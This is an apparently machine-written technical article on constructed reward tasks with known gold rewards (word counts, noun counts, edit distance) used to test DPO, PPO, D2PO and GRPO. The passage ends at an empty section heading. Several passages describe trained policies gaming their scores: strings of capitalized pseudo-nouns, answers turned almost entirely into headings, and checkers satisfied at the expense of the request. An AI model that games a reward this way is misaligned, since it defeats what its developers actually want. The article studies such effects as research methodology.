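# Constructed reward tasks with known preferences as testbeds for preference-based fine-tuning

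## Preference-based fine-tuning and the case for a known reward

Preference-based fine-tuning methods adjust a language model after its initial training on text. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, rather than giving the model correct answers to copy. A training procedure then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time, and added that there had been little public work on its flaws.

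A constructed reward task uses the same training procedure but replaces the human judges with a score the researcher chooses in advance, such as the number of words from a given list that an answer contains. This score determines the result of every comparison. The trained behavior has no practical use, but the researcher knows the true preference between any two answers and can measure how much of it a model has learned.

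### Preference pairs and reward models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model being trained is the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the model it starts from is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. By convention, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other (the loser).

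To learn anything general from such labels one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on how far its reward exceeds the other's:

$$P(y_1 \text{ is preferred}) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$$

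Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two answers have equal rewards, each is equally likely to win the comparison. A reward advantage of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and an advantage of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no probability, because only differences in reward enter the formula. The scale of the reward determines how noisy the labels are. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, makes the outcome of most close comparisons nearly certain.

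A reward model is a network that estimates this hidden reward from the labels. It is often a copy of the reference model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the preference pairs. The loss is small when the model scores preferred answers well above their rivals.

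### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy to produce high-scoring answers. Doing this without restraint tends to go badly. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and Casper and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which language models trained without a penalty for drifting often ended up writing nonsense. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

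$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this divergence.

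This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, a common one with reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a rare one with probability 0.1 and reward 1. The optimal policy gives the rare answer a probability of about 0.23 when $\beta = 1$ and about 0.86 when $\beta = 0.25$. The better answer gains in both cases, by an amount that depends on its reference probability and on $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

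The solution is hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and that sum has far too many terms to compute for all but very short answers.

### DPO and PPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets around $Z(x)$ with a short piece of algebra, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows. Take logarithms of the optimum and solve for the reward:

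$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so when one substitutes this expression into it, the term cancels. What remains is the probability of a label in terms of two language models, both of which give probabilities that are easy to compute. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

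$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h_w - \beta h_l)\big]$$

Here $h_w$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the preferred answer, and $h_l$ is the same quantity for the other answer.

This is the reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward, which is why researchers call this term the policy's implicit reward. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly.

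Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs a separate reward model. The policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a KL penalty is subtracted from the score. The algorithm then makes the choices that led to better-than-expected scores more likely. Schulman and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to keep each update small. Once the ratio between the new and old probability of a choice leaves a narrow band around 1, moving it further away does not improve the objective. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, in practice, PPO also trains a second network to estimate the expected score.

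In practice, DPO and PPO differ in where their answers come from. Basic DPO trains offline on a fixed set of answer pairs, while PPO trains on answers from the current policy. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that although PPO's answers are new, their scores come from a reward model fitted to preference data collected earlier. Mistakes in that model carry over to the policy.

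In theory, both methods aim at the same optimal policy. Tajwar and colleagues observe that reaching it would take full data coverage and infinite computation. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) adds that both methods can recover the true optimum when the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true reward and the policy is flexible enough to represent the best policy. The guarantee no longer holds if either is too limited.

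*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small counterexample in which DPO lowers the expected true reward below its starting value. The example uses comparisons among three answers and a policy too restricted to represent the optimum. DPO fails even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and an optimizer that finds the exact minimum of the loss. Fitting an accurate reward model first and then optimizing against it would have raised the expected true reward. The outcome also depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and DPO avoids the failure if comparisons between the first two answers heavily outnumber the rest.

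The loss went down as it should, so only someone who could look up the true reward would have noticed this failure.

### What human labels leave unobserved

With human labels, an experimenter sees only people's choices, not the reward $r^*$ that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes lies behind them. If a model fine-tuned on human preferences seems to give poor answers, the experimenter cannot tell why from the choices alone. The labellers may have been careless or disagreed with one another; Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three well-known projects. The labels may have been fine, but the reward model may have learned to reward some accidental feature of the preferred answers. The reward model may have been good and the reinforcement learning unstable. The answers may even be good and the evaluation wrong.

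These explanations are hard to separate because the available checks depend on each other. Casper and colleagues note that when the true reward is unknown, researchers usually assess a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the result. That result depends on the quality of both the reward model and the policy training. The test also relies on human approval, which supplied the training labels, so errors in training and evaluation will tend to coincide. For example, if people reliably overrate confident answers, a model that has learned to sound confident will pass.

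When labellers truly disagree, there may be no single $r^*$ to find. Current methods mostly treat such disagreement as noise around one common reward. Casper and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation that better technique within RLHF will not remove.

The original DPO experiments include both situations. In one task, Rafailov and colleagues had a language model continue film reviews and defined the true reward as the output of a sentiment classifier, a separate model that estimates how positive a text is. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, they measured average true reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when they gave PPO the classifier's score directly in place of a learned reward model. Errors in the reward model therefore cannot have been the whole reason for PPO's shortfall in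 that task; something in the optimization itself was reducing reward. They could make this diagnosis only because they could give PPO the true reward. It comes from one small task with one older model (GPT-2), and a better-tuned PPO might have done better.

The summarization task had no known reward, so GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, served as judge. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. To check the judge, GPT-4 and human raters also compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47% of the time under one prompt and 54% under another that also asked about conciseness, while human raters preferred them 58% of the time. GPT-4's choice of winner depended on the prompt's wording, so the earlier four-point gap may not mean much. The human raters were an imperfect standard too, since two of them agreed on only 65% of these comparisons.

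### What a known reward buys

The most obvious benefit of a known reward is that it saves money. In *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on learning from feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) put the price of 1,000 human comparisons at $300. They paid $3,000 for one set of training labels and another $242 each time people evaluated a model. At that rate, human evaluation of Rafailov and colleagues' 22 sentiment runs would cost over $5,000 if each run were evaluated once, and they scored each run many times. A language model judge is cheaper but not free. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, spent $60 per run on 500 labels from GPT-4. A rule that counts words costs almost nothing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also cited the expense of human labels as their reason for using a trained model as the judge.

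Because the gold reward, the score that defines the true preference in an experiment, is easy to compute, Singhal and colleagues could track it on held-out prompts throughout training. They could also test the reward model as the policy changed. At successive points in training, they drew pairs of answers from the current policy and counted how often the reward model and the gold reward scored the same answer higher. With human judges, each of these measurements would need its own round of annotation, because the answers are newly generated each time.

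A known reward also makes experiments repeatable, because a program gives the same pair the same score every time, while annotators tire and are replaced. Researchers can therefore rerun an experiment with different random seeds and attribute the variation in results to training. Singhal and colleagues averaged over three such runs.

Perhaps the most useful feature of a known reward is that researchers can change one factor and hold the rest fixed, as in the experiment that gave PPO the true sentiment score. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which proposes a more cautious variant of DPO, goes further. Its synthetic test uses a true reward and a class of policies chosen so that the class contains the best policy. Researchers can then measure how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and separately how far the optimizer stopped from the maximum of its own objective. An ordinary experiment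 combines both shortfalls in a single score.

Even when the reward is known, there is still a choice about how to turn scores into preference labels. The simplest method, which Gao and colleagues use, is always to mark the higher-scoring answer as preferred. These labels record which answer scored higher but not by how much. They also fit the Bradley–Terry model awkwardly, because a label that never varies corresponds to an infinite difference in reward, so training can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models afterwards to correct for this.

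The alternative is to draw each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, as *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) does with a reward hidden from the learner. This method requires choosing a scale for the reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) sets the scale so that the average preference probability is 0.9, so roughly one label in ten contradicts the true order. Two experiments with the same gold reward can therefore give their learners quite different data.

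### Three grades of known preference

Researchers use the word "known" for arrangements that differ a good deal in what they know.

A written rule is the strictest kind of known reward. Singhal and colleagues reward short texts for containing words from a fixed list, or for the number of different nouns. The gold reward of any text is then exact, and anyone with the program can reproduce it. A noun count is exact only relative to the software that identifies nouns, but that software makes the same mistakes every time. One can also see why a text got its score. If an answer earns 12, one can point to the 12 words. Often one can also describe a perfect answer, which gives a maximum score to compare results with. However, an exact reward doesn't show whether learning to satisfy the rule resembles learning what people want.

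In the second arrangement, a fixed trained model defines the true reward. Gao and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter reward model, already trained on human comparisons, and used it to label the data for smaller reward models. The sentiment classifier in the DPO experiments had the same role. The score of every answer is again exact and repeatable, and a preference learned from human data is presumably closer to human taste than a word count is. But nobody can write down what the model rewards or say which answer it would score highest. If a policy produces text that this gold model overrates, the gold score rises and the experiment counts it as a success, because the evaluation measures agreement with the gold model and not the quality of the text.

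The third arrangement is a simulated annotator, a program or model meant to imitate a person, including their mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark built on simulated robots, argued that perfectly consistent labels are unrealistic. Their annotator starts from an exact reward and adds adjustable flaws. One makes choices noisier under the Bradley–Terry model, another flips a fixed share of labels, and another gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. Lee and colleagues switch on one flaw at a time and still measure success by the true reward. The reward and the error process are both specified exactly, but it is a guess that people make errors in these ways.

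In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues simulated annotators by prompting commercial language models in 13 different ways and flipping 25% of the resulting training labels at random. The flip rate is known exactly, but answers have no underlying score, so the researchers compare models by how often each one beats a fixed opponent. Their evidence for realism is that, without the random flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three human judges 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a further human judge. Dubois and colleagues chose the human judges from 34 crowdworkers, keeping the 16 whose choices matched the researchers' own more than 70% of the time.

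## How word-collection, unique-noun and similar tasks are designed

Singhal and colleagues built four synthetic tasks to test D2PO, a training method that keeps updating its reward model as the policy changes. In each task, a program computes the gold reward. Three of the tasks start from OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters. Training it with D2PO for 2,000 steps takes about two and a half hours on at most three GPUs. The fourth task, Math Expressions, starts from the larger OPT-1.3b, which the researchers first fine-tuned on 500,000 worked examples.

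### The four scoring rules

**Word Collector** takes its vocabulary from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with answers from various language models and ratings by GPT-4. Singhal and colleagues picked out the 30 most frequent content words in it, meaning words like "information" as opposed to "the" or "of". The policy receives a prompt from UltraChat, a set of chat-style requests, and writes an answer of about 50 words. It earns one point for each listed word that appears. With $W$ for the list, the gold reward is

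$$r^*(y) = \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[\,w \text{ appears in } y\,]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Repeating a word earns nothing, so the maximum is 30. The first preference pairs are a sample of UltraFeedback pairs with new labels. Singhal and colleagues wanted a sparse signal here. Most changes to an answer leave its score where it was, and the listed words don't naturally turn up together, so the policy has to learn to fit several of them into one short text.

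**Unique Nouns** counts the different nouns in an answer of 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The open-source text-processing library spaCy identifies the nouns. The first pairs again come from UltraFeedback. The signal is much denser than in Word Collector, because almost any sentence contains some nouns and each new one raises the score. Singhal and colleagues found this the easiest of their rules to optimize and use it to measure how quickly a reward can steer a policy.

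**Contrastive Distillation** compares two language models' opinions of a text. The policy continues a fragment of Wikipedia, 5 to 15 tokens long, and the score is high if OPT-1.3b finds the continuation likely and OPT-125m does not:

$$r^*(x,y) = \log p_{\text{1.3b}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{125m}}(y \mid x)$$

OPT-125m itself writes the answers in the first pairs. Singhal and colleagues chose this rule because a difference of log-probabilities has the same form as the implicit reward in DPO. The resemblance has a neat consequence. Suppose the reference model is OPT-125m and put this reward into the formula for the optimal policy:

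$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{125m}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{1.3b}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{125m}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the small model's probabilities cancel and the best policy is OPT-1.3b. The experiments use $\beta = 0.05$, which raises the ratio of the two models' probabilities to the 20th power. A text to which the larger model assigns a 10% higher probability than the small one then gains a factor of almost 7 before normalization. These results are approximate in practice, because the researchers first tune OPT-125m lightly on the initial pairs. The reward has an explicit formula, but nobody can tell from it which text would score highest. In that respect the task resembles those that use a trained model as judge.

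**Math Expressions** has a single correct answer. The prompt is a randomly generated piece of arithmetic and the policy must solve it step by step, always working out the deepest sub-expression next, leftmost first, and rewriting the whole expression each time. For (((5 + 1) × (3 + 8)) × 3) the correct chain runs ((6 × (3 + 8)) × 3), ((6 × 11) × 3), (66 × 3), 198. The gold reward is

$$r^*(x,y) = -\sum_k d(y_k, s_k)$$

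where $s_k$ is the correct $k$-th step, $y_k$ is what the policy wrote there, and $d$ is the edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. A perfect chain scores 0. In one of the published examples the policy works out 21 − 5 as 18, carries the 18 into the next step and finishes at 34, where the right result is 32. It scores −3, for one wrong character in each of three steps. A chain that reaches the right number in a different order loses points as well. Random generation supplies both the prompts and the first pairs.

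### From a score to a label

One prompt in the Word Collector examples is a request for a memo on the legal requirements for terminating an employee. Two sampled answers score 6 and 8, though neither is a memo. The rule marks the answer with 8 as preferred, and repeating the comparison would always give the same result.

A Bradley–Terry draw treats the same two scores as odds. The gap is 2, and the logistic function gives

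$$\sigma(8-6) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

so the better answer wins about 88 draws in 100 and the worse one wins the other 12. The table applies the formula to this pair and to others that Singhal and colleagues print.

| Task and prompt | Scores | Gap | Chance that the higher score wins the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Collector, employee memo | 6 and 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Word Collector, web application | 7 and 10 | 3 | 0.95 |
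| Word Collector, recorded sales talk | 18 and 13 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Unique Nouns, women in Mexico's economy | 11 and 12 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Unique Nouns, time-tracking app | 40 and 35 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Contrastive Distillation, US census | 0.0625 and 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive Distillation, county seat | 0.41 and 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

With fixed labels, all seven pairs look alike to the learner, with one winner and one loser. With random draws, the Contrastive Distillation labels would be close to coin flips, while a gap of 5 in Word Collector would almost never produce a wrong label. This difference comes from the units of the score, so a researcher who wanted noisy labels in all four tasks would have to choose a multiplier for each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that, because rewards can be rescaled, a Bradley–Terry reward model can also be fitted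 to noise-free labels. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) explicitly takes this view of its own deterministic choices, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood as a fitting criterion and not as a claim about how noisy human choices are.

Fixed labels also discard the margin between two answers' scores, and more data doesn't recover it. Squaring every Word Collector score would leave every comparison unchanged, so a learner can't determine from any number of fixed labels whether 8 beats 6 by as much as 10 beats 8. Randomly drawn labels do preserve this information, in how often each answer wins over many comparisons, but some of those labels are wrong.

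Other methods can keep the margin without that drawback. One is to record the probability itself, 0.88, as a "soft" label. Gao and colleagues used a validation set of such labels when they rescaled their reward models. Another is to attach a response time to each choice, as *ResponseRank* (2025) does in a synthetic experiment that uses lists of 20 random numbers instead of texts. The experiment produces labels by always favoring the higher utility, by Bradley–Terry draws, and with a drift-diffusion model. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates at a rate set by the difference in utility until it reaches a threshold, so clear preferences tend to produce fast choices. Response time therefore gives the learner information about preference strength that the choice alone does not.

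Basic DPO uses only which answer in a pair is preferred, not by how much. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* lists this as a weakness, because DPO treats one answer as good and the other as bad, while a reward model can score degrees of quality. A small experiment by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, shows how far training on direction alone can push a policy. Their gold reward is the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, wrote 5.9 headings on average. They trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, and the average rose to 81.1. The model had learned to turn almost every word into a heading. Training it to imitate the three-heading answers instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it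 to 1.1.

Both answers in those pairs had fewer headings than the model already wrote. The answer with more headings was labeled as better, and neither the rule nor the data indicated that any particular number was enough.

### Relabelling existing pairs

Creating a new task of this type takes little work with the code that Singhal, Lambert and colleagues released with D2PO. One starts from a public version of UltraFeedback that has two answers per prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The function `get_synth_rewards` scores both answers under the new rule. One then stores each comparison as a row with three fields: `question` for the prompt, `response_j` for the preferred answer and `response_k` for the other.

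The texts stay the same and the old label is ignored. A careful, accurate answer that GPT-4 preferred goes in `response_k` if the other answer contains more of the listed words. The same 1,000 pairs could be training data for both Word Collector and Unique Nouns, with the order reversed in some of them, which makes it easy to change only the preference.

The rules have short names in the code, such as `bagofwords` for Word Collector and `unique_nns` for Unique Nouns, and users can define more in the same file. Rows can also include a `magnitude` field for the size of the preference. This field is intended to improve reward models, but the paper's experiments didn't use it.

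The rule has two more uses after this first step. During training, users can pass its name where the program expects a reward model, and the rule then labels the policy's own new answers. For evaluation, the example script loads a saved copy of the policy every 100 steps, has it answer 200 held-out prompts, and scores the answers with the rule.

The drawback of relabelling is that the answers in UltraFeedback come from chat models far more capable than the policy, OPT-125m. The first pairs show which words affect the reward, but in prose that OPT-125m would rarely write. Contrastive Distillation avoids this mismatch at the start because it begins with answers that OPT-125m wrote.

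### Length limits, maximum scores and ties

A reward that counts items in the output favors long answers unless length is limited or penalized. The D2PO code limits most of the synthetic tasks to 50 tokens, compared with 256 for realistic chat, so a policy can raise its score only by changing which words it uses. The alternative is to subtract a penalty for length. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) does this in a task that rewards a policy for producing one particular sentence, because otherwise the policy could keep generating text until the sentence appeared. However, the penalty becomes part of the gold reward, so the task designer has to decide how many extra words a success is worth, a decision that a hard limit avoids.

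The 50-token limit also determines what a perfect answer looks like. Collecting all 30 words would take at least 30 of the 50 tokens, which leaves little room for grammar. The Unique Nouns score can't exceed 50, and reaches it only if every token is a different noun. In Math Expressions the maximum score is 0, and every prompt has a known answer that achieves it. Contrastive Distillation has no maximum known in advance, so its scores are informative only when compared with each other.

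Knowing the maximum also helps readers catch errors in reported results. The text of the D2PO paper gives a Word Collector score of about 35, which is impossible under the rule as described, so either the number or the description must be wrong. Readers could not detect such an error in a reward model's scores.

Whole-number scores produce ties. For example, the two sampled chains that Singhal and colleagues print for (((5 + 1) × (3 + 8)) × 3) are identical and perfect, so both score 0. The researchers leave ties out when they measure a reward model's accuracy. In training data, one can drop ties or label them at random, and Geng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a few would do little harm. When they ran DPO on pairs with three headings on each side, the average hardly moved, from 5.9 to 6.1. But a policy also learns nothing from a tied pair, and ties should become more common as it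 gets close to the maximum, because more of its answers are equally good. A rule with a low maximum can therefore run out of usable comparisons when training is going well.

### What the score leaves out

The formulas for Word Collector and Unique Nouns contain $y$ but not $x$, so the answer that earned 8 points for the memo prompt would also have earned 8 for a request to write a web application. A policy could therefore do well by learning one answer and giving it to every prompt. This keeps the tasks simple, but good results on them are no evidence that a method can learn preferences that depend on the prompt. Contrastive Distillation does depend on the prompt, through the two models' conditional probabilities, and in Math Expressions the prompt fully determines which answers score well.

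The rules also differ in how far they pull a policy from ordinary text, a pull that the KL penalty works against. Singhal and colleagues chose the word list partly because fairly realistic text can score well on it. In Unique Nouns, by contrast, the answers that earned 35 and 40 points are bare strings of capitalized words.

Those strings also show that a noun count is exact only as a count of the words spaCy tags as nouns. The 35-point answer contains 35 different words, counting "Archive" and "Archives" separately, so spaCy must have tagged every one of them as a noun, including "Understand" and "Add". Those two words are normally verbs, but spaCy's count defines the preference in this task. If spaCy tags "Understand" as a noun, including it makes an answer better, and a reward model that learned the usual grammatical definition of a noun would be less accurate on this task.

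Strictly speaking, the policy is learning to use words that one program labels as nouns in the contexts where the policy puts them, whether or not they are nouns. A list of capitalized words with no surrounding sentence is unusual input for a tagger, so the labels may well be wrong most often in the answers that score highest. Anyone repeating the experiment would need the same version of the tagger, since a different one could change some of the true preferences. Word Collector avoids this problem because checking for a listed word takes no linguistic judgement.

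### Rules stated in the prompt

A policy trained on Word Collector never sees the word list and has to infer from labels what the judge prefers. Much of the newer work with rule-scored text comes from instruction-following research, where the prompt contains the rule. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) attaches requirements to ordinary requests, for example a recipe for tiramisu in which no word may occur twice. A short Python function checks each requirement. The paper's test set, IFBench, has 58 kinds of requirement, and a separate training set, IFTrain, has 29. Both extend the earlier IFEval benchmark, which has 25.

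Many of these rules count the same things as the D2PO tasks. The lists in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) include how often a given word or letter occurs, how many words, sentences or paragraphs an answer has, and whether it avoids forbidden words, periods or exclamation marks. Unlike in the D2PO tasks, the prompt states a target, such as "at least five times", and the checker returns pass or fail. Because the prompt sets the rule, the rule always matters. The target can also vary from prompt to prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether a policy trained on one range of numbers could handle another, such as 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. Policies did consistently worse on this test than when the ranges matched. Training on a range wider than the test range worked about as well as matching it, and often better.

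Preference pairs are harder to find with pass-or-fail scoring than with a count, because a count can rank almost any two answers, while pass-or-fail scoring can rank them only if one passes and the other fails. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote prompts with up to five requirements, collected answers from five language models, and paired an answer that met every requirement with one that missed at least one. Depending on the model, only 6% to 26% of answers met every requirement. The models also tended to succeed on the same prompts. Of the fully correct cases, 54% had one requirement and 2% had five, so the policy was trained mostly on easy prompts.

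The researchers then compared DPO on these pairs with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Starting from the same model, GRPO reached 85.8% on IFEval and DPO reached 76.9%. Pyatkin and colleagues see this as an advantage of having the checker score hard prompts as well as easy ones. They may be right, but GRPO also trained the model on its own answers, while DPO trained it on other models' answers, and this difference could also explain the gap.

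Some requirements can't be checked by a short program. *VerIF* (2025) covers length, keywords, format, content and style, and combines program checks with a language model as judge. Without the judge, accuracy on IFEval fell from 84.5% to 74.7%. On CFBench, another instruction-following benchmark, removing the judge lowered the score from 72% to 59%, while removing the program checks made almost no difference. Pyatkin and colleagues adjusted the reward for answers that pass the checker, with a bonus if a general reward model also scores them highly and a deduction if it doesn't. They did this to stop policies from satisfying the checker at the expense of the request. Either mixture may well be better for building a usable assistant, but its drawback in a controlled experiment is that a trained model then determines part of the true preference.

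### How much credit to give for a partial success

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compared giving half a point with giving nothing when a response met only one of a prompt's two requirements. They added the same two IFBench requirements to every UltraFeedback prompt in a dataset, for example that the response must start with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The true goal was to meet both requirements. When the model already met one requirement much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring could teach it both. When the starting rates were similar, both schemes tended to work.

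Their explanation uses a simplified model of the training step. If changing one answer's probability doesn't directly affect the others, an answer gains or loses at a rate proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. Suppose the policy gives a half-right answer 30% of the time and a fully right one 1% of the time, and all else scores 0. With half points the average is 0.16. The push on the half-right answer is 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.10, and the push on the right answer is 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008. The half-right answer grows twelve times as fast although its reward is lower, and as the policy concentrates on it the rare better answer becomes rarer. With all-or-nothing scoring the average is 0.01, and the fully right answer is the only one that gains. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay from half points can be arbitrarily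 long if the right answer is rare enough at the start. Real models don't always behave this way. In some of their own runs the policy learned both requirements quickly from half points, even where all-or-nothing scoring failed.

Clay and colleagues' task shows that a reward can be too sparse to learn from. The policy has to produce an exact 14-word line of film dialogue, and under the sparse rule it earns a point only if the complete line appears. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after 40 steps without progress. Another that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned, because it almost never received a reward. Clay and colleagues then scored answers by their edit distance from the line instead, so that near misses earned partial reward. They conclude that a dense and correct reward can teach a model behavior it would practically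 never have produced.

The two results are compatible because partial credit makes further improvement easier in one task but not in the other. Each character that brings an answer closer to the target line also makes the next improvement easier to find. Starting a response with a verb does not help a model meet an unrelated requirement, so the model can earn the half point and improve no further. All-or-nothing scoring worked for Shang and colleagues only because the model sometimes met both requirements by luck.

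Math Expressions also scores outputs by edit distance, but Singhal and colleagues trained the model on 500,000 worked examples before preference training, so it had learned what a correct chain looks like.

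## Training experiments on rule-scored text tasks

DPO makes a separate reward model optional, and Singhal and colleagues used their four tasks to test whether one is still useful. They expected it to help when labels are scarce, because they thought a model needs fewer examples to learn to judge answers than to learn to write good ones. If so, a reward model trained on a few gold labels could label many more answers for the policy to learn from. They call these labels, which are easier to get but less reliable, silver labels.

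### The D2PO procedure

D2PO first trains both models on the same 1,600 gold-labeled pairs, the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and the policy with DPO. It then repeats a cycle. In Word Collector, the task that rewards words from a fixed list, one cycle goes like this:

1. The policy writes 32 new pairs of answers.
2. The reward model scores every answer and marks the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred.
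3. The policy trains on these silver-labeled pairs with the DPO loss.
4. The program picks the two pairs in which the reward model's scores were closest, and the word-counting rule gives them gold labels.
5. The reward model trains on the two gold labels, and so does the policy.
6. The program discards the 32 pairs and starts again.

The reward model never trains on silver labels, so its own mistakes don't enter its training data. Picking the pairs with the closest scores puts the gold labels where the reward model is least certain. Random picks generally worked about as well, and the researchers used them for Contrastive Distillation.

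Most of the methods compared with D2PO are the same loop with one part removed. Removing the gold labels from the loop leaves DPO on fresh answers with a reward model that stays fixed from the start. Removing the reward model and labeling the fresh pairs with the rule gives DPO on fresh answers with gold labels. Ordinary offline DPO uses neither fresh answers nor a reward model.

| Task | Gold labels before the loop | Gold labels during the loop | Silver labels |
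|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | 1,600 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Word Collector | 1,600 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Contrastive Distillation | 1,600 | 2,000 | 64,000 |
| Math Expressions | 1,600 | 2,000 | 32,000 |

Every method gets the same total number of gold labels on a given task. Offline DPO on Word Collector, for example, gets all 5,600 in advance. Methods with a fixed reward model also get 64,000 silver labels on every task, up to four times as many as D2PO gets. The reported score is the mean gold reward on 200 held-out prompts, averaged over three training runs.

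### Fifty thousand labels collected in advance

Before testing D2PO, Singhal and colleagues compared three methods that collect all their gold labels at the start, giving each method 50,000 labels. The table shows the final gold reward. Higher is better on every task, and 0 is a perfect score in Math Expressions.

| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
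|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO on fresh answers with a fixed reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

DPO on fresh answers did best on all four tasks. Its score of −3.5 on Math Expressions is about the penalty for one wrong digit carried through three steps. PPO also trains on fresh answers, but it did worse than offline DPO on two tasks. On one of these, Word Collector, the difference is only 0.2 points and may be noise, since the paper doesn't report the spread between runs for these scores.

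Singhal and colleagues take the gap between the two DPO rows as evidence that sampling from the current policy helps. Sampling probably explains part of the gap, but the better row also uses a reward model and the other doesn't. Offline DPO may also have done worse in Unique Nouns and Word Collector because the UltraFeedback pairs differ from OPT-125m's own writing. That mismatch can't explain the whole gap, because newly sampled answers also helped in Contrastive Distillation, where there is no such mismatch.

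### A small budget spent during training

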